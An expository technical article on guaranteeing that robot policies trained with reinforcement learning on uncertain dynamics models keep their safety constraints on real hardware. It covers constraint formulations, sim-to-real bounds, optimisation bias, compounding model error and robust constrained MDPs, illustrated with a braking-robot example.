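# Guaranteeing that a robot policy trained on an uncertain model respects its constraints in deployment

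## What it means for a trained policy to satisfy a constraint

A robot policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the robot's observations to its next action. Engineers often find this rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts the rule to increase the total reward. Trial and error on a real machine is slow and can break it, so most of it is done on a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The model may be a physics simulator or a function fitted to recorded data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) says that the common approach in robotics is to train in a simulator with randomised physics and then transfer the policy to the hardware.

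No model matches the real robot exactly, and the difference between the dynamics used in training and those of the robot is called the sim-to-real gap. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) hold that the gap can't be eliminated in practice and doesn't need to be, because a policy can work well despite it. When the robot must also avoid collisions or falls, the hard part is showing, before it moves, that the policy will stay within those limits despite the gap.

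### Reward, cost and budget

The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states s, actions a, dynamics p that give the probability of each next state, a reward r(s, a) for progress on the task, and a separate cost c(s, a) for whatever the designer wants to limit. The problem, as Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, pose it for a robot trained in simulation, is to choose the policy π that solves

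maximise J(π, p⋆) subject to C(π, p⋆) ≤ d.

Here J is the expected total reward of a run, C is its expected total cost, d is the budget, and p⋆ is the dynamics of the real robot. As and colleagues discount later steps, multiplying the reward and cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Other authors sum over a fixed number of steps without discounting. Because cost is separate from reward, the designer doesn't have to decide how many seconds saved are worth one collision.

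The constraint applies to the cost under the robot's true dynamics p⋆, but training can only compute C(π, p̂) for some model p̂. Because p̂ contains errors, a policy can stay within the budget under p̂ and exceed it on the robot.

A braking problem small enough to solve by hand has all of these pieces. A wheeled robot drives towards a wall at v = 2 m/s. Its policy is a single number D, the distance from the wall at which it brakes as hard as it can. Friction slows it at a rate μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and floor and g is 9.81 m/s², so it travels v²/(2μg) before it stops, or 0.41 m at μ = 0.5. The value of μ is fixed for this robot on this floor, but nobody has measured it. The engineers believe it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the stopping distance could be anywhere from 0.68 m down to 0.29 m.

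That range of μ is the engineers' plausible set, the set of dynamics models that prior knowledge and data have not ruled out. Reward falls as D grows, because a robot that brakes early loses time. Cost is 1 if the robot hits the wall and 0 otherwise. If μ is 0.5, the best safe policy brakes about 0.41 m from the wall, but the engineers cannot know that without measuring μ.

### Three kinds of constraint

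"The robot satisfies its constraint" can mean several things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, which fall into three kinds.

The CMDP above bounds expected cost, meaning that the total cost, averaged over many runs, must not exceed d. This kind of constraint is popular partly because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, so a training algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and otherwise run unchanged.

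A chance constraint limits the probability that a run contains any unsafe step: P(at least one unsafe step in the run) ≤ ε. A hard constraint requires every step of every run to be safe. Wachi and colleagues also consider a total budget that every run must respect, and show that it becomes a limit on each step if the algorithm tracks the remaining budget.

A policy that bumps an obstacle once in each of 10 runs out of 100 averages 0.1 bumps per run, and so does a policy that bumps it ten times in a single run out of 100. An expected-cost budget therefore either allows both or rules out both, even though their violation probabilities are 10 percent and 1 percent. A hard constraint, which allows no bumps, rules out both.

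The first two kinds are related because the probability that a run contains an unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps in it, as Wachi and colleagues show using the union bound. An expected count of at most 0.01 therefore keeps the violation probability at or below 1 percent. The bound gives no information once the allowed expected count reaches 1. The count must also be undiscounted, because with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at time 500 adds less than 0.01 to the total.

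*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines its probabilistic constraint for each time step. If failures are independent across steps, requiring 99.9 percent satisfaction at each step still allows a violation in about 63 percent of 1,000-step runs.

Brunke and colleagues rank safety in three levels, with hard constraints at the top, probabilistic constraints in the middle, and expected-cost constraints at the bottom, alongside methods that merely encourage safe behaviour. Frauenknecht and colleagues likewise call a budget on expected cost insufficient in many scenarios. This judgement seems right for collisions with people, but too harsh for something like motor wear, where the owner cares about the average.

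Stricter constraints usually lower the reward, and a hard constraint requires disturbances with a known maximum size. Under Gaussian noise, which has no maximum, generally no policy can guarantee a hard limit on the robot's position.

The braking robot has no noise, so for a given μ and D it hits the wall on every run or on none. The three kinds therefore coincide for any budget below 1.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

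An engineer may still want to say that the braking robot will "probably" stop in time. That probability describes the engineer's knowledge of μ. Uncertainty about which dynamics model is true is epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the robot or its surroundings that remains even when the dynamics are known, such as grit that lies in a different place on each run. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two in a single equation:

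x_{t+1} = f⋆(x_t, a_t) + w_t.

The function f⋆ is fixed but unknown, so uncertainty about it is epistemic. The noise w_t is drawn anew at every step. Vignola and colleagues bound the expected cost, averaging over the noise and the starting state but not over candidates for f⋆. Their constraint therefore limits one robot's average cost over many runs.

Suppose the braking robot uses D = 0.6 m, so it stops in time if μ is at least 0.34. An engineer who regards every value of μ from 0.3 to 0.7 as equally likely will put the chance of a crash at about 10 percent. But μ is the same on every run, so the robot crashes either every time or never. If μ is 0.32, it hits the wall every time.

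The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the class of models, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026). A richer model, one that tracks more hidden variables, can turn apparent noise into something learnable. A model with one μ for the whole floor has to treat damp patches as noise, whereas a model with a map of the damp patches can learn them. More data does not always reduce uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) contains a constructed case in which no amount of data from ordinary deployment reduces the uncertainty, while one observation of a different type removes it. In braking, for example, a thousand logs of gentle stops show only that μ exceeds the small value those stops required, but one emergency stop in an empty hall would determine μ.

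Robot learning has three common ways to represent epistemic uncertainty.

Domain randomization represents model uncertainty as a distribution over physical parameters and trains one policy across many simulators whose parameters are drawn from it. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) treats the real robot as one fixed parameter value, while the simulator draws a new value for each episode. As and colleagues regard the distribution as a prior for the unknown robot. The designer chooses this distribution, and the choices vary widely. For the humanoid in *Pro-HOI* (2026), static friction ranges from 0.3 to 1.6 and dynamic friction from 0.3 to 1.2, while in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), both range from 0.5 to 1.2. The sampling code also affects the distribution. The bicycle team found that its simulator's standard routine drew the two coefficients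 independently and then clipped dynamic friction wherever it exceeded static friction, which produced too many samples with equal coefficients, so the team rewrote the routine. Any probability computed over such draws depends on these choices, and the draws alone cannot show whether the distribution matches a real floor.

A Gaussian process, or GP, is a probability distribution over functions. It starts from a prior mean m(z), where z is a state and action together, and a kernel k(z, z′), which sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together. After n observations y at inputs Z, with noise variance σ_w², the prediction for one coordinate of the next state has mean and variance

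m_n(z) = m(z) + k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + σ_w² I)⁻¹ (y − m(Z)),

σ_n²(z) = k(z, z) − k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k_n(z),

where k_n(z) holds the kernel values between z and the data, and K_n those among the data. The variance is small near the data and returns to its prior value far away. The observations y do not appear in it, so with a fixed kernel the error bars depend on where the data lie and stay the same however badly the predictions missed. To connect them with the real robot, Vignola and colleagues assume that the true function differs from the prior mean by a function whose norm, roughly its size and roughness as the kernel measures them, is at most a known number B. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise in the data, the true function lies within b_n σ_n(z) of the mean at every input and after every round of data. The multiplier b_n grows with B. All functions inside that band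 form a plausible set, and its validity rests on a value of B that somebody has to supply.

Neural networks cope better than GPs with many dimensions and with the abrupt changes that contact produces, so Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used an ensemble of them in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Each network trains on its own random resample of the data and outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance within each network estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between networks estimates epistemic uncertainty. Five networks were enough in all their experiments. They simulate a run in one of two ways. The first uses a single network for every step, which fits a robot whose true dynamics do not change during the run. The second picks a network at random for each step, which mixes epistemic uncertainty with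 aleatoric uncertainty. In a one-dimensional random walk that Frauenknecht and colleagues show, this makes the system look much more random than it is. An ensemble has no counterpart to the GP's norm bound. Five networks with the same architecture and overlapping data can make the same wrong prediction, most easily where they have no training data.

### Questions to ask of a guarantee

Two teams may each claim that their robot is safe with 99 percent probability and mean different things. Readers can ask four questions to find out what each team has shown.

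Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. A proof for every friction coefficient μ from 0.3 to 0.7 does not cover a wet floor with μ = 0.25, where the robot needs 0.82 m to stop. Structure can let a small check cover many cases. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) separates guarantees based on properties such as monotonicity from those based on sampling statistics or on a bound on how fast the system's behaviour varies. Braking is monotone because more friction always shortens the stop, so a test at μ = 0.3 covers the whole range. A legged robot with dozens of uncertain parameters seldom has a worst case that is so easy to identify.

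The probability in a guarantee may be taken over the noise in repeated runs of one robot, over draws of the simulator's parameters, or over the data the engineers collected. Many guarantees contain two probabilities. The violation probability ε is the chance, under a stated distribution, that a new draw breaks the constraint. The confidence, 1 − β or 1 − δ, is the chance, over the samples or data used, that the guarantee is true. A guarantee with ε = 0.01 and 99.9 percent confidence over sampled values of μ still allows a 100 percent crash rate on the one real floor.

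A policy called "safe" may have an expected cost below d = 5, or it may be guaranteed to make no contact at any step, so a safety claim needs to specify which kind of constraint it covers.

A simple pass rate is sound for a policy chosen before the test. A policy that fails in 20 percent of simulators has about an 11 percent chance of passing in ten independently drawn ones. If a team tries twenty such policies, each on ten fresh draws, the chance that at least one passes is about 90 percent, and the team will want to deploy that one. If the same draws also guided the choice of policy, the team has to account for the search in its calculation or test the chosen policy again on draws that played no part in the choice.

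## Why a policy that is safe in its model can be unsafe on the robot

A policy can meet its cost budget in training and exceed it on the robot for at least five reasons. Training may average the cost over many models. Optimising for reward may favour policies whose cost the model underestimates. Small prediction errors may grow during a run, the policy may enter states that the model's data never covered, and the robot may have properties, such as a delay, that every model leaves out. Real failures probably often involve several of these.

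### Averaging over models

Under domain randomization, the constrained problem usually becomes

maximise E_ξ J(π, p_ξ) subject to E_ξ C(π, p_ξ) ≤ d,

where ξ stands for the physical parameters of one simulator, p_ξ for its dynamics, and E_ξ for the average over the distribution that the designer chose. As and colleagues warn that this average can be lower than the cost on the real robot.

The braking robot with D = 0.60 m crashes on about 10 percent of the floors that the engineers consider possible. If they draw μ uniformly from their range and allow an average cost of 0.1, training will settle on this distance, because braking later brings more reward until the budget is used up. But 0.1 is an average over floors, and on any single floor the robot's cost is either 0 or 1. It is 0 on a floor with μ = 0.5, but on a floor with μ = 0.32 the robot needs 0.64 m to stop, so its cost is 1, ten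 times the budget.

Simulating more floors would not help, because the average would only settle closer to 0.1, and the constraint on C(π, p⋆) concerns one robot on one floor. The average is useful for predicting how many robots will crash across many floors. A company that sold 1,000 of these robots to customers whose floors followed the uniform distribution should expect about 100 to crash.

### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

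A policy can also break its budget without any averaging, because a single simulator that differs slightly from the robot is enough. As and colleagues derive a limit on the damage. Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost that the real robot would run up from state s onwards under the policy π. It satisfies

V(s) = E_a [ c(s, a) + γ E_{s′∼p⋆} V(s′) ].

Now run the same policy in the simulator p_ξ and record the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The sum over t of γᵗ [V(s_t) − γ V(s_{t+1})] collapses to V(s₀), because everything else cancels. Averaged over starting states, V(s₀) is the real cost C(π, p⋆). Substituting the equation for V(s_t) into the sum gives

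C(π, p⋆) = C(π, p_ξ) + γ E [ Σ_t γᵗ ( E_{s′∼p⋆} V(s′) − E_{s′∼p_ξ} V(s′) ) ],

where the outer average is over simulated runs. The real cost is therefore the simulated cost plus a correction for each simulated step. The correction is the change in expected future cost if that one step had followed the real dynamics.

To bound the correction, As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance W_ξ(s, a) between the two predictions of the next state. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one prediction into the other. For two models without noise, it is simply the distance between the two predicted states. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the bracket is at most L · W_ξ(s, a), by a standard result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so averaging over simulators gives Lemma 4.1 of the SPiDR paper:

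C(π, p⋆) ≤ E_ξ C(π, p_ξ) + (γL / (1 − γ)) · E_ξ E_{(s,a)∼ρ_ξ} W_ξ(s, a).

Here ρ_ξ is the discounted share of time the policy spends at each state-action pair in simulator ξ. Model errors at state-action pairs the policy never visits in simulation therefore do not count.

The factor γ/(1 − γ) reflects the length of the task, since an error can occur at every step. It equals 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. The constant L measures how much a small displacement can change later cost, so it is larger beside a staircase than in an empty hall.

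L and W must also use the same measure of distance. In their paper, As and colleagues state L in the 1-norm, which adds up the differences across coordinates, and W in the 2-norm, which is straight-line distance. Mixing the two can require an extra factor of up to √n for a state with n coordinates, or about 5.5 when n is 30.

An example from the same paper illustrates the bound. A robot starts in state 0 and moves once, either to state 1, where it receives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, or to state 2, where both are 0. With γ = 0.9, the expected total cost is 9 times the probability of reaching state 1. With a model error of 0.01, action a₁ leads to state 1 with probability 0.51 in simulation and 0.52 in reality, and action a₂ with probability 0.50 in simulation and 0.51 in reality. The budget is 4.59, exactly the simulated cost of a₁. Training picks a₁ because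 it brings more reward, but its real cost is 4.68, which is over the budget.

The bound predicts this excess exactly. The models differ by 0.01 at the first step only, that step has weight 0.1, and L is 10, so the extra term is 90 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.09. Because a₁ uses the entire budget in simulation, a mismatch of any size pushes the real cost over it. As and colleagues present the example as a failure of domain randomization, but all of its simulators are identical, so averaging over them does not cause the excess.

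Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, express the same point as slack, the amount by which the real cost stays below the limit. They define the simulation margin as the real limit minus the limit used in simulation. The slack they can guarantee is this margin minus the sim-to-real gap, apart from a small correction for runs of finite length. If the two limits are equal, the margin is zero and cannot absorb any of the gap. A constraint binds, meaning that the best policy reaches the cost limit, whenever incurring more cost increases reward. Driving faster, braking later and passing closer to an obstacle all increase both cost and reward, so binding constraints are common in robotics.

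Tangri and Calliess measure the gap by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any event. This version needs no L, because a cost of at most c_max per step already limits V. However, the error in the dynamics is multiplied by c_max γ/(1 − γ)², which grows roughly with the square of the task's length and is 9,900 for γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1. A further term covers differences in the starting state. Total variation also exaggerates small errors between models without noise. If two such models place the robot a millimetre apart, their total variation is 1, the maximum, even if one is a nearly perfect simulator of the other.

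Neither version gives a useful bound for the braking robot. The Wasserstein version needs a finite L, and none exists because V jumps from 0 to 1 at the last point where braking still works. The dynamics have no noise, so any error in μ makes the total variation distance 1. If the cost rose with the energy of the impact, V would no longer jump and the Wasserstein version would be usable. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general inequality for learned models, which yields either version depending on the choice of distance.

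### Optimisation that exploits model error

The bound gives the largest possible excess, but a model error can also help the robot. If the real floor has more grip than the simulated one, for example, the robot stops early. Optimisation makes errors more likely to harm than to help, because it selects the policies that look best in the model, and some of them look good only because of the errors.

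Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimization bias. Let θ be the policy's parameters, J(θ, ξ) its expected reward in simulator ξ, and Ĵ_n(θ) its average reward over n simulators drawn at random. The bias is

b = E [ max_θ Ĵ_n(θ) ] − max_θ E_ξ [ J(θ, ξ) ].

The first term is the score of the policy that does best on n sampled simulators, measured on those same simulators and averaged over many draws of n simulators. The second is the best score any policy can achieve across the whole distribution.

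The bias b is never negative, by Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum. For any fixed policy θ, the highest score on every draw of simulators is at least as high as the score of θ, so E[max Ĵ_n] ≥ E[Ĵ_n(θ)] = E_ξ[J(θ, ξ)]. This includes the best policy, so b ≥ 0. The selected policy cannot outperform the best policy across the whole distribution, so its score overstates its performance there by at least b on average.

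Muratore and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person in a catapult who doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus. The person must set the spring to keep the flight as low as possible, but gravity and the spring itself differ between the planets. With one sampled planet, the person can choose the setting that gives a height of zero there, so the sampled score is always perfect, even though no single setting is perfect on both planets. If the planets are equally likely and the best compromise gives an average height of h, the bias is h with one sample. With two samples, the person sees both planets half the time and has to compromise, so the bias falls to h/2.

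The same reasoning shows that the bias cannot grow as n increases. An average over n + 1 simulators is also the average of the n + 1 smaller averages that each leave out one simulator. Because a single policy has to suit all of these smaller averages, its best score is no higher than the average score from choosing the best policy for each one separately.

The estimated cost of the policy that training selects tends to be too low, for the same reason that a team that tries many policies will probably find one that passes a short test by luck. Of 100 policies that each fail in 10 percent of runs, about 12 will show no failure in 20 independent simulated runs, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. Whichever of these 12 the team deploys will still fail in 10 percent of runs, even if the simulator is perfectly accurate. A training algorithm compares far more than 100 candidates, although many are too similar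 to count as independent tries.

More simulators and longer tests reduce the bias but cannot remove an error that all the simulators share. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) note in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* that the overestimate gets worse when the model omits physical phenomena. If every simulator overstated the grip of one painted strip of floor, a policy that drove at random would seldom brake there, so the error would hardly affect its average cost. But a policy trained to brake as late as possible would learn to brake on that strip every time. A model can therefore be accurate on average and badly wrong for the policy that training selects.

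Aljalbout and colleagues describe policies that score well in simulation simply by exploiting such inaccuracies and corner cases. Planning has the same weakness. Chou, Ozay and Berenson write in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* that a planner "can and will exploit errors in the learned model", producing plans that the real system cannot follow.

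### Errors that compound over time

A model that predicts one step accurately may still predict a whole run badly, because each prediction starts from the result of the last. Suppose the model is wrong by 1 cm at every step, and the dynamics stretch any existing error by a factor of 1.2 per step. The total error then follows

e_{t+1} = 1.2 e_t + 1 cm, which gives e_t = (1.2ᵗ − 1) / 0.2 cm.

The model's prediction error is about 13 cm after 7 steps and about 59 cm after 14. A policy that planned to pass an obstacle with 30 cm to spare could therefore hit it, even though a check of one-step accuracy would have found an error of only 1 cm.

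The growth factor matters more than the size of the error at each step. With a factor of 1, the error after 14 steps would be 14 cm, but with a factor of 0.8 it would never exceed 5 cm, however long the run. The factor depends on both the robot and its policy. A legged robot that starts to tip tends to tip further, while a policy that steers the robot back towards its intended path shrinks deviations. This feedback is one reason many policies work on real robots despite poor long-range predictions.

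Lemma 4.1 accounts for this growth through L. If one step's cost changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance and deviations grow by a factor g per step, then V changes by at most ℓ(1 + γg + γ²g² + …) per unit of distance. For γ = 0.99 and g = 0.8, the sum in parentheses is about 4.8. For g = 1.2, it grows without limit, and the bound is useless unless something else caps the cost.

Chou and colleagues analyze a controller that pulls the robot back to the planned path at some rate. The model's error pushes the robot away, and the possible error increases as the robot strays. The net rate of return is the controller's rate minus a term proportional to how quickly the model's error can change from place to place. If the net rate is negative, the region where the robot might be can grow rapidly, so the robot can plan only a short way ahead.

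In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) limit the growth of model error during training by starting many short simulated runs from states the system has already visited. The algorithm shortens the runs when the models in its ensemble disagree more. This keeps the training data closer to reality, but the finished policy still has to complete the full task on the robot.

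### States outside the model's data

A learned model is usually accurate near its training data and less accurate further away. Chou and colleagues put this into a formula. If e_i is the model's error at training point z_i, and the error changes by at most L_e per unit of distance, then the error at a new point z is at most

min_i { L_e ‖z − z_i‖ + e_i }.

If L_e = 0.5 and the model's error is 0.01 at a data point, the error bound is 0.02 at a distance of 0.02 from that point and 1.01 at a distance of 2. L_e has to be estimated from samples, and the estimate holds only with a stated probability. Planning is also restricted to a region close to the data, because the estimate may not hold outside it.

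Training tends to move a policy out of the region that the model's data cover. The data came from earlier, usually slower or clumsier behaviour, and reward pushes the new policy towards speeds and manoeuvres that the data do not contain. This makes compounding errors worse. An error takes the robot off its planned path, where the model is less accurate, so the next error is larger.

Zanger and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two causes. The cost of a new policy is at most the known cost of the old one, plus the change that the model predicts, plus an error term. The error term depends on how much the policy has changed and how inaccurate the model is. If the policy stays the same, the error term is zero however inaccurate the model is, because the old policy's real cost is already known.

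The term grows quickly once the policy changes. With γ = 0.99, a 1 percent change in the policy and a 1 percent error in the model, both in total variation, make it about 12 times the largest one-step inconsistency in the model's cost estimates. The exact bound is too strict and too hard to compute for practical use, so Zanger and colleagues replace its worst cases with averages. Their algorithm is therefore designed for approximate safety, without a strict guarantee.

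Ma and colleagues measured the effect in 100 random 8-by-8 grid worlds, which were small enough for them to solve the constrained problem exactly. In each of 30 rounds, the algorithm collected 500 samples with its current policy, refitted the model and computed a new policy. The version that ignored uncertainty in its model eventually came close to the best possible policy, but along the way it produced more policies that broke the cost limit than any version that allowed for uncertainty. The extra data did correct the model, but some of it came from policies that were already unsafe, so a robot that has to be safe on its first run can't rely on this correction.

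Physics simulators are less prone to this, because the laws of motion hold even where nobody has collected data. But their fitted parameters can still be inaccurate there. For example, engineers who tune a tyre model on slow drives have little evidence about how the tyres behave in a skid.

### Effects missing from every model

So far, a good enough choice of parameters or enough data could in principle have made the model correct. Some differences lie outside the whole family of models. Aljalbout and colleagues list many of them:

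- Many simulators treat motors as if they responded at once and in proportion to the command, while real motors lag and have dead zones in which small commands do nothing.
- A battery's voltage drops under heavy load, which reduces the force available just when the robot needs it most.
- Manufacturers build filters and current limits into motor controllers and often give users no access to them.
- Messages between components arrive late or get lost.
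- Heat and wear change the machine over hours or months.

Safety features can make the robot behave less like its model. Engineers often give the real robot virtual walls, or a routine that slows it when messages stop arriving, but leave these out of the simulator. The robot then responds to the policy's actions in ways that never occurred in training.

Randomising the wrong parameters in simulation can make an unsafe policy look safe, as a braking delay shows. Suppose the engineers of the braking robot choose D = 0.68 m, which is enough for every μ from 0.3 to 0.7. The real robot takes 0.1 seconds to begin braking after the policy sends the command, and at 2 m/s it covers 0.2 m in that time. The remaining 0.48 m is enough only if μ is at least about 0.425, so a policy that passed on every simulated floor now crashes on nearly a third of the range. Only a large delay has this effect. Aljalbout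 and colleagues put the latency of motor electronics at hundreds of microseconds, which would shift the braking point by less than 2 mm.

A generous margin for one error sometimes covers another. If the engineers had included friction down to μ = 0.23, training for the worst case would have given D = 0.89 m, which is enough to cover both μ = 0.3 and the delay. This may partly explain why wide randomisation often works better than its assumptions suggest.

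Such protection is a matter of luck, because the distance lost to a delay grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 1 m/s, a policy designed for μ = 0.23 would start braking 0.22 m from the wall. If the actual μ were 0.3, the robot would travel 0.10 m during the delay and another 0.17 m while braking, so it would hit the wall despite having passed the test at the higher speed.

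A delay also undermines the bound of As and colleagues, which assumes that the simulator and the robot share the same states. With a delay, the next state depends on commands that have not yet reached the motors, as well as on the current position, speed and action. Engineers can fix this by adding recent commands to the state and a delay to the simulator, but only if they know the delay exists.

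### Task success and safety can transfer differently

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a robot's success on its first real attempt does not prove the simulator was good enough, because a policy that transfers its task success to the robot may also transfer an invalid safety assumption. In experiments by As and colleagues, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within the constraint budget in simulation but exceeded it on both a real race car and a real four-legged robot.

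*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared success rates and safety violation rates in simulation with those on a real robot arm. It tested three policies that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Each policy worked in four scenes involving clutter or a cabinet drawer, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs per scene. Across the twelve combinations of policy and scene, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for safety violations. The types of failure did recur, however. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening the drawer both in simulation and on the real arm.

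The low correlation is suggestive but far from conclusive. With 30 runs, a true violation rate of 20 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and that noise alone would weaken any correlation. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged safety on the real arm while software judged it in simulation. In the wider simulated tests, no policy broke the safety rules in the standard clutter scenes, so the violation rates may also have varied too little to show a relationship.

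A policy can also complete fewer tasks on the robot without becoming less safe. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot completed 98.3 percent of its tasks in simulation but 90.0 percent in 500 real trials, where it had to cope with sensor noise and motor delays. Its safety rate hardly changed, from 99.1 to 99.2 percent. Training had limited the average cost of the worst outcomes rather than the average over all outcomes, which led the policy to keep well clear of obstacles. This clearance kept the sim-to-real gap from causing more collisions. The laboratory also had the same layout as the simulation.

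## Requiring safety under every plausible model

A policy that is safe on average, or under one model, may still be unsafe on the real robot. Robust methods therefore require the policy to stay within its budget under every model in the plausible set 𝒫. If 𝒫 contains the real dynamics p⋆, then

C(π, p⋆) ≤ max_{p∈𝒫} C(π, p) ≤ d,

so the policy is safe on the robot. The argument needs no distribution over robots. The real robot is one fixed system, so the engineers never have to decide how likely μ = 0.32 is, only whether it is possible.

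For the braking robot, this means D = 0.68 m, the stopping distance at μ = 0.3, instead of the 0.60 m that an average cost of 0.1 allowed.

Requiring safety under every plausible model reduces reward. If μ is really 0.5, the robot brakes 0.27 m earlier than it has to. Data can reduce this loss by shrinking the set of plausible models. For example, a test showing that μ is at least 0.4 would allow D = 0.51 m. If the set is too wide, there may be no safe policy. A robot that enters a corridor at 2 m/s, 0.5 m from the wall, is not guaranteed to stop in time if μ may be 0.3. It would have to enter at 1.7 m/s or less.

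### The robust constrained problem

Adding a worst case to both parts of the CMDP gives the robust CMDP:

maximise min_{p∈𝒫} J(π, p) subject to max_{p∈𝒫} C(π, p) ≤ d.

The model that minimises reward does not necessarily maximise cost. Suppose the braking robot has to reach a charging point at the wall and creeps the remaining distance after it stops. Cost is highest on the floor with μ = 0.3, because the robot might hit the wall. Reward is lowest on the floor with μ = 0.7, because the robot stops 0.39 m short and has the furthest to creep.

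This mismatch breaks the standard method of subtracting a multiple λ of the cost from the reward. With a single model, J − λC is the total of one combined reward, r − λc. In the robust problem, the reward and the cost each have their own worst model, so the combination of their worst-case values is not the total of the combined reward under any single model.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, show that gradient-based training can stop at a poor policy even with only two models. In their example, changing to a better action improves the objective under one model but worsens the constraint under the other, and the two effects cancel. The resulting policy's combined objective is worse than the best by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), or about 1.7 for a discount factor γ of 0.9.

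The multiplier method also requires strong duality, meaning that the best λ gives the same optimal value as the original constrained problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) explains why the usual proof of strong duality fails. That proof blends the frequencies with which two policies visit each state, then finds a third policy with the blended frequencies. Such a policy may not exist when each policy has a different worst model.

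### What theory can and cannot solve

Even without a constraint, computing the worst-case cost of one given policy is NP-hard for a general set 𝒫. Most theory therefore assumes a rectangular set. In the strictest version, (s, a)-rectangularity, the next-state probabilities at each state-action pair can vary independently of those at other pairs. Dynamic programming can then find the worst outcome at each pair separately and combine the results. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the weakest assumption under which this method finds optimal policies.

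Uncertain friction does not fit this assumption. One value of μ applies to the whole floor, but a rectangular set that covers μ from 0.3 to 0.7 also includes floors where friction jumps between those values from one centimetre to the next. A policy that is safe for the larger set is still safe for the robot, but it may be needlessly cautious. Keeping one fixed model for the whole run avoids this excess caution but makes the computation harder. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding the best deterministic policy for this problem is NP-hard, by reduction from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

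*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) restores duality by allowing mixed policies, which pick one ordinary policy at random before each run and follow it throughout. Duality then holds as long as some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. But the constraint applies only to the mixture's average, so a mixture could meet a budget of d by using a policy with cost 0 in half the runs and one with cost 2d in the other half.

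Zhang and colleagues' efficient algorithm covers only contamination sets, in which the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − κ and can be anything with probability κ. It also assumes a fail state that the robot can never leave, with zero reward and every constraint violated. The worst case is then always a jump to the fail state, so the robust problem becomes an ordinary one with discount factor γ(1 − κ), where γ is the original discount factor. In a simulated car-racing task, they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.925 and 0.90, which corresponds to κ of about 3 and 5 percent. The resulting policies kept to their constraints better when engine power, inertia or braking strength changed.

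A contamination set describes most sim-to-real gaps poorly. When the dynamics are noise-free, a millimetre's error counts as a complete mismatch, as it does under total variation, so the set contains the real robot only if κ = 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for general uncertainty sets, the usual iterative methods, which choose the best action separately in each state, cannot solve the constrained problem.

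Kitamura and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP with finitely many states and actions. It followed the gradient of either the objective or the constraint, whichever was further from its target, instead of adding the two gradients. An erratum now states that this main result is incorrect. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states, two actions and two models. Gradient descent that starts at a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 stays near it, although another policy has a cost of 0.1. The paper also proves that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard even when the set of dynamics is (s, a)-rectangular.

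*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* bounds the number of training iterations. The hardness result implies that, unless P = NP, any such bound must depend on further conditions or on iterations that take a lot of computation.

These results are more of an obstacle to finding the best policy than to guaranteeing safety. If the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular and there are finitely many states, dynamic programming can efficiently compute a trained policy's worst-case cost. If that cost is below d, the policy is safe under every model in the set, even if we don't know how much reward it gives up.

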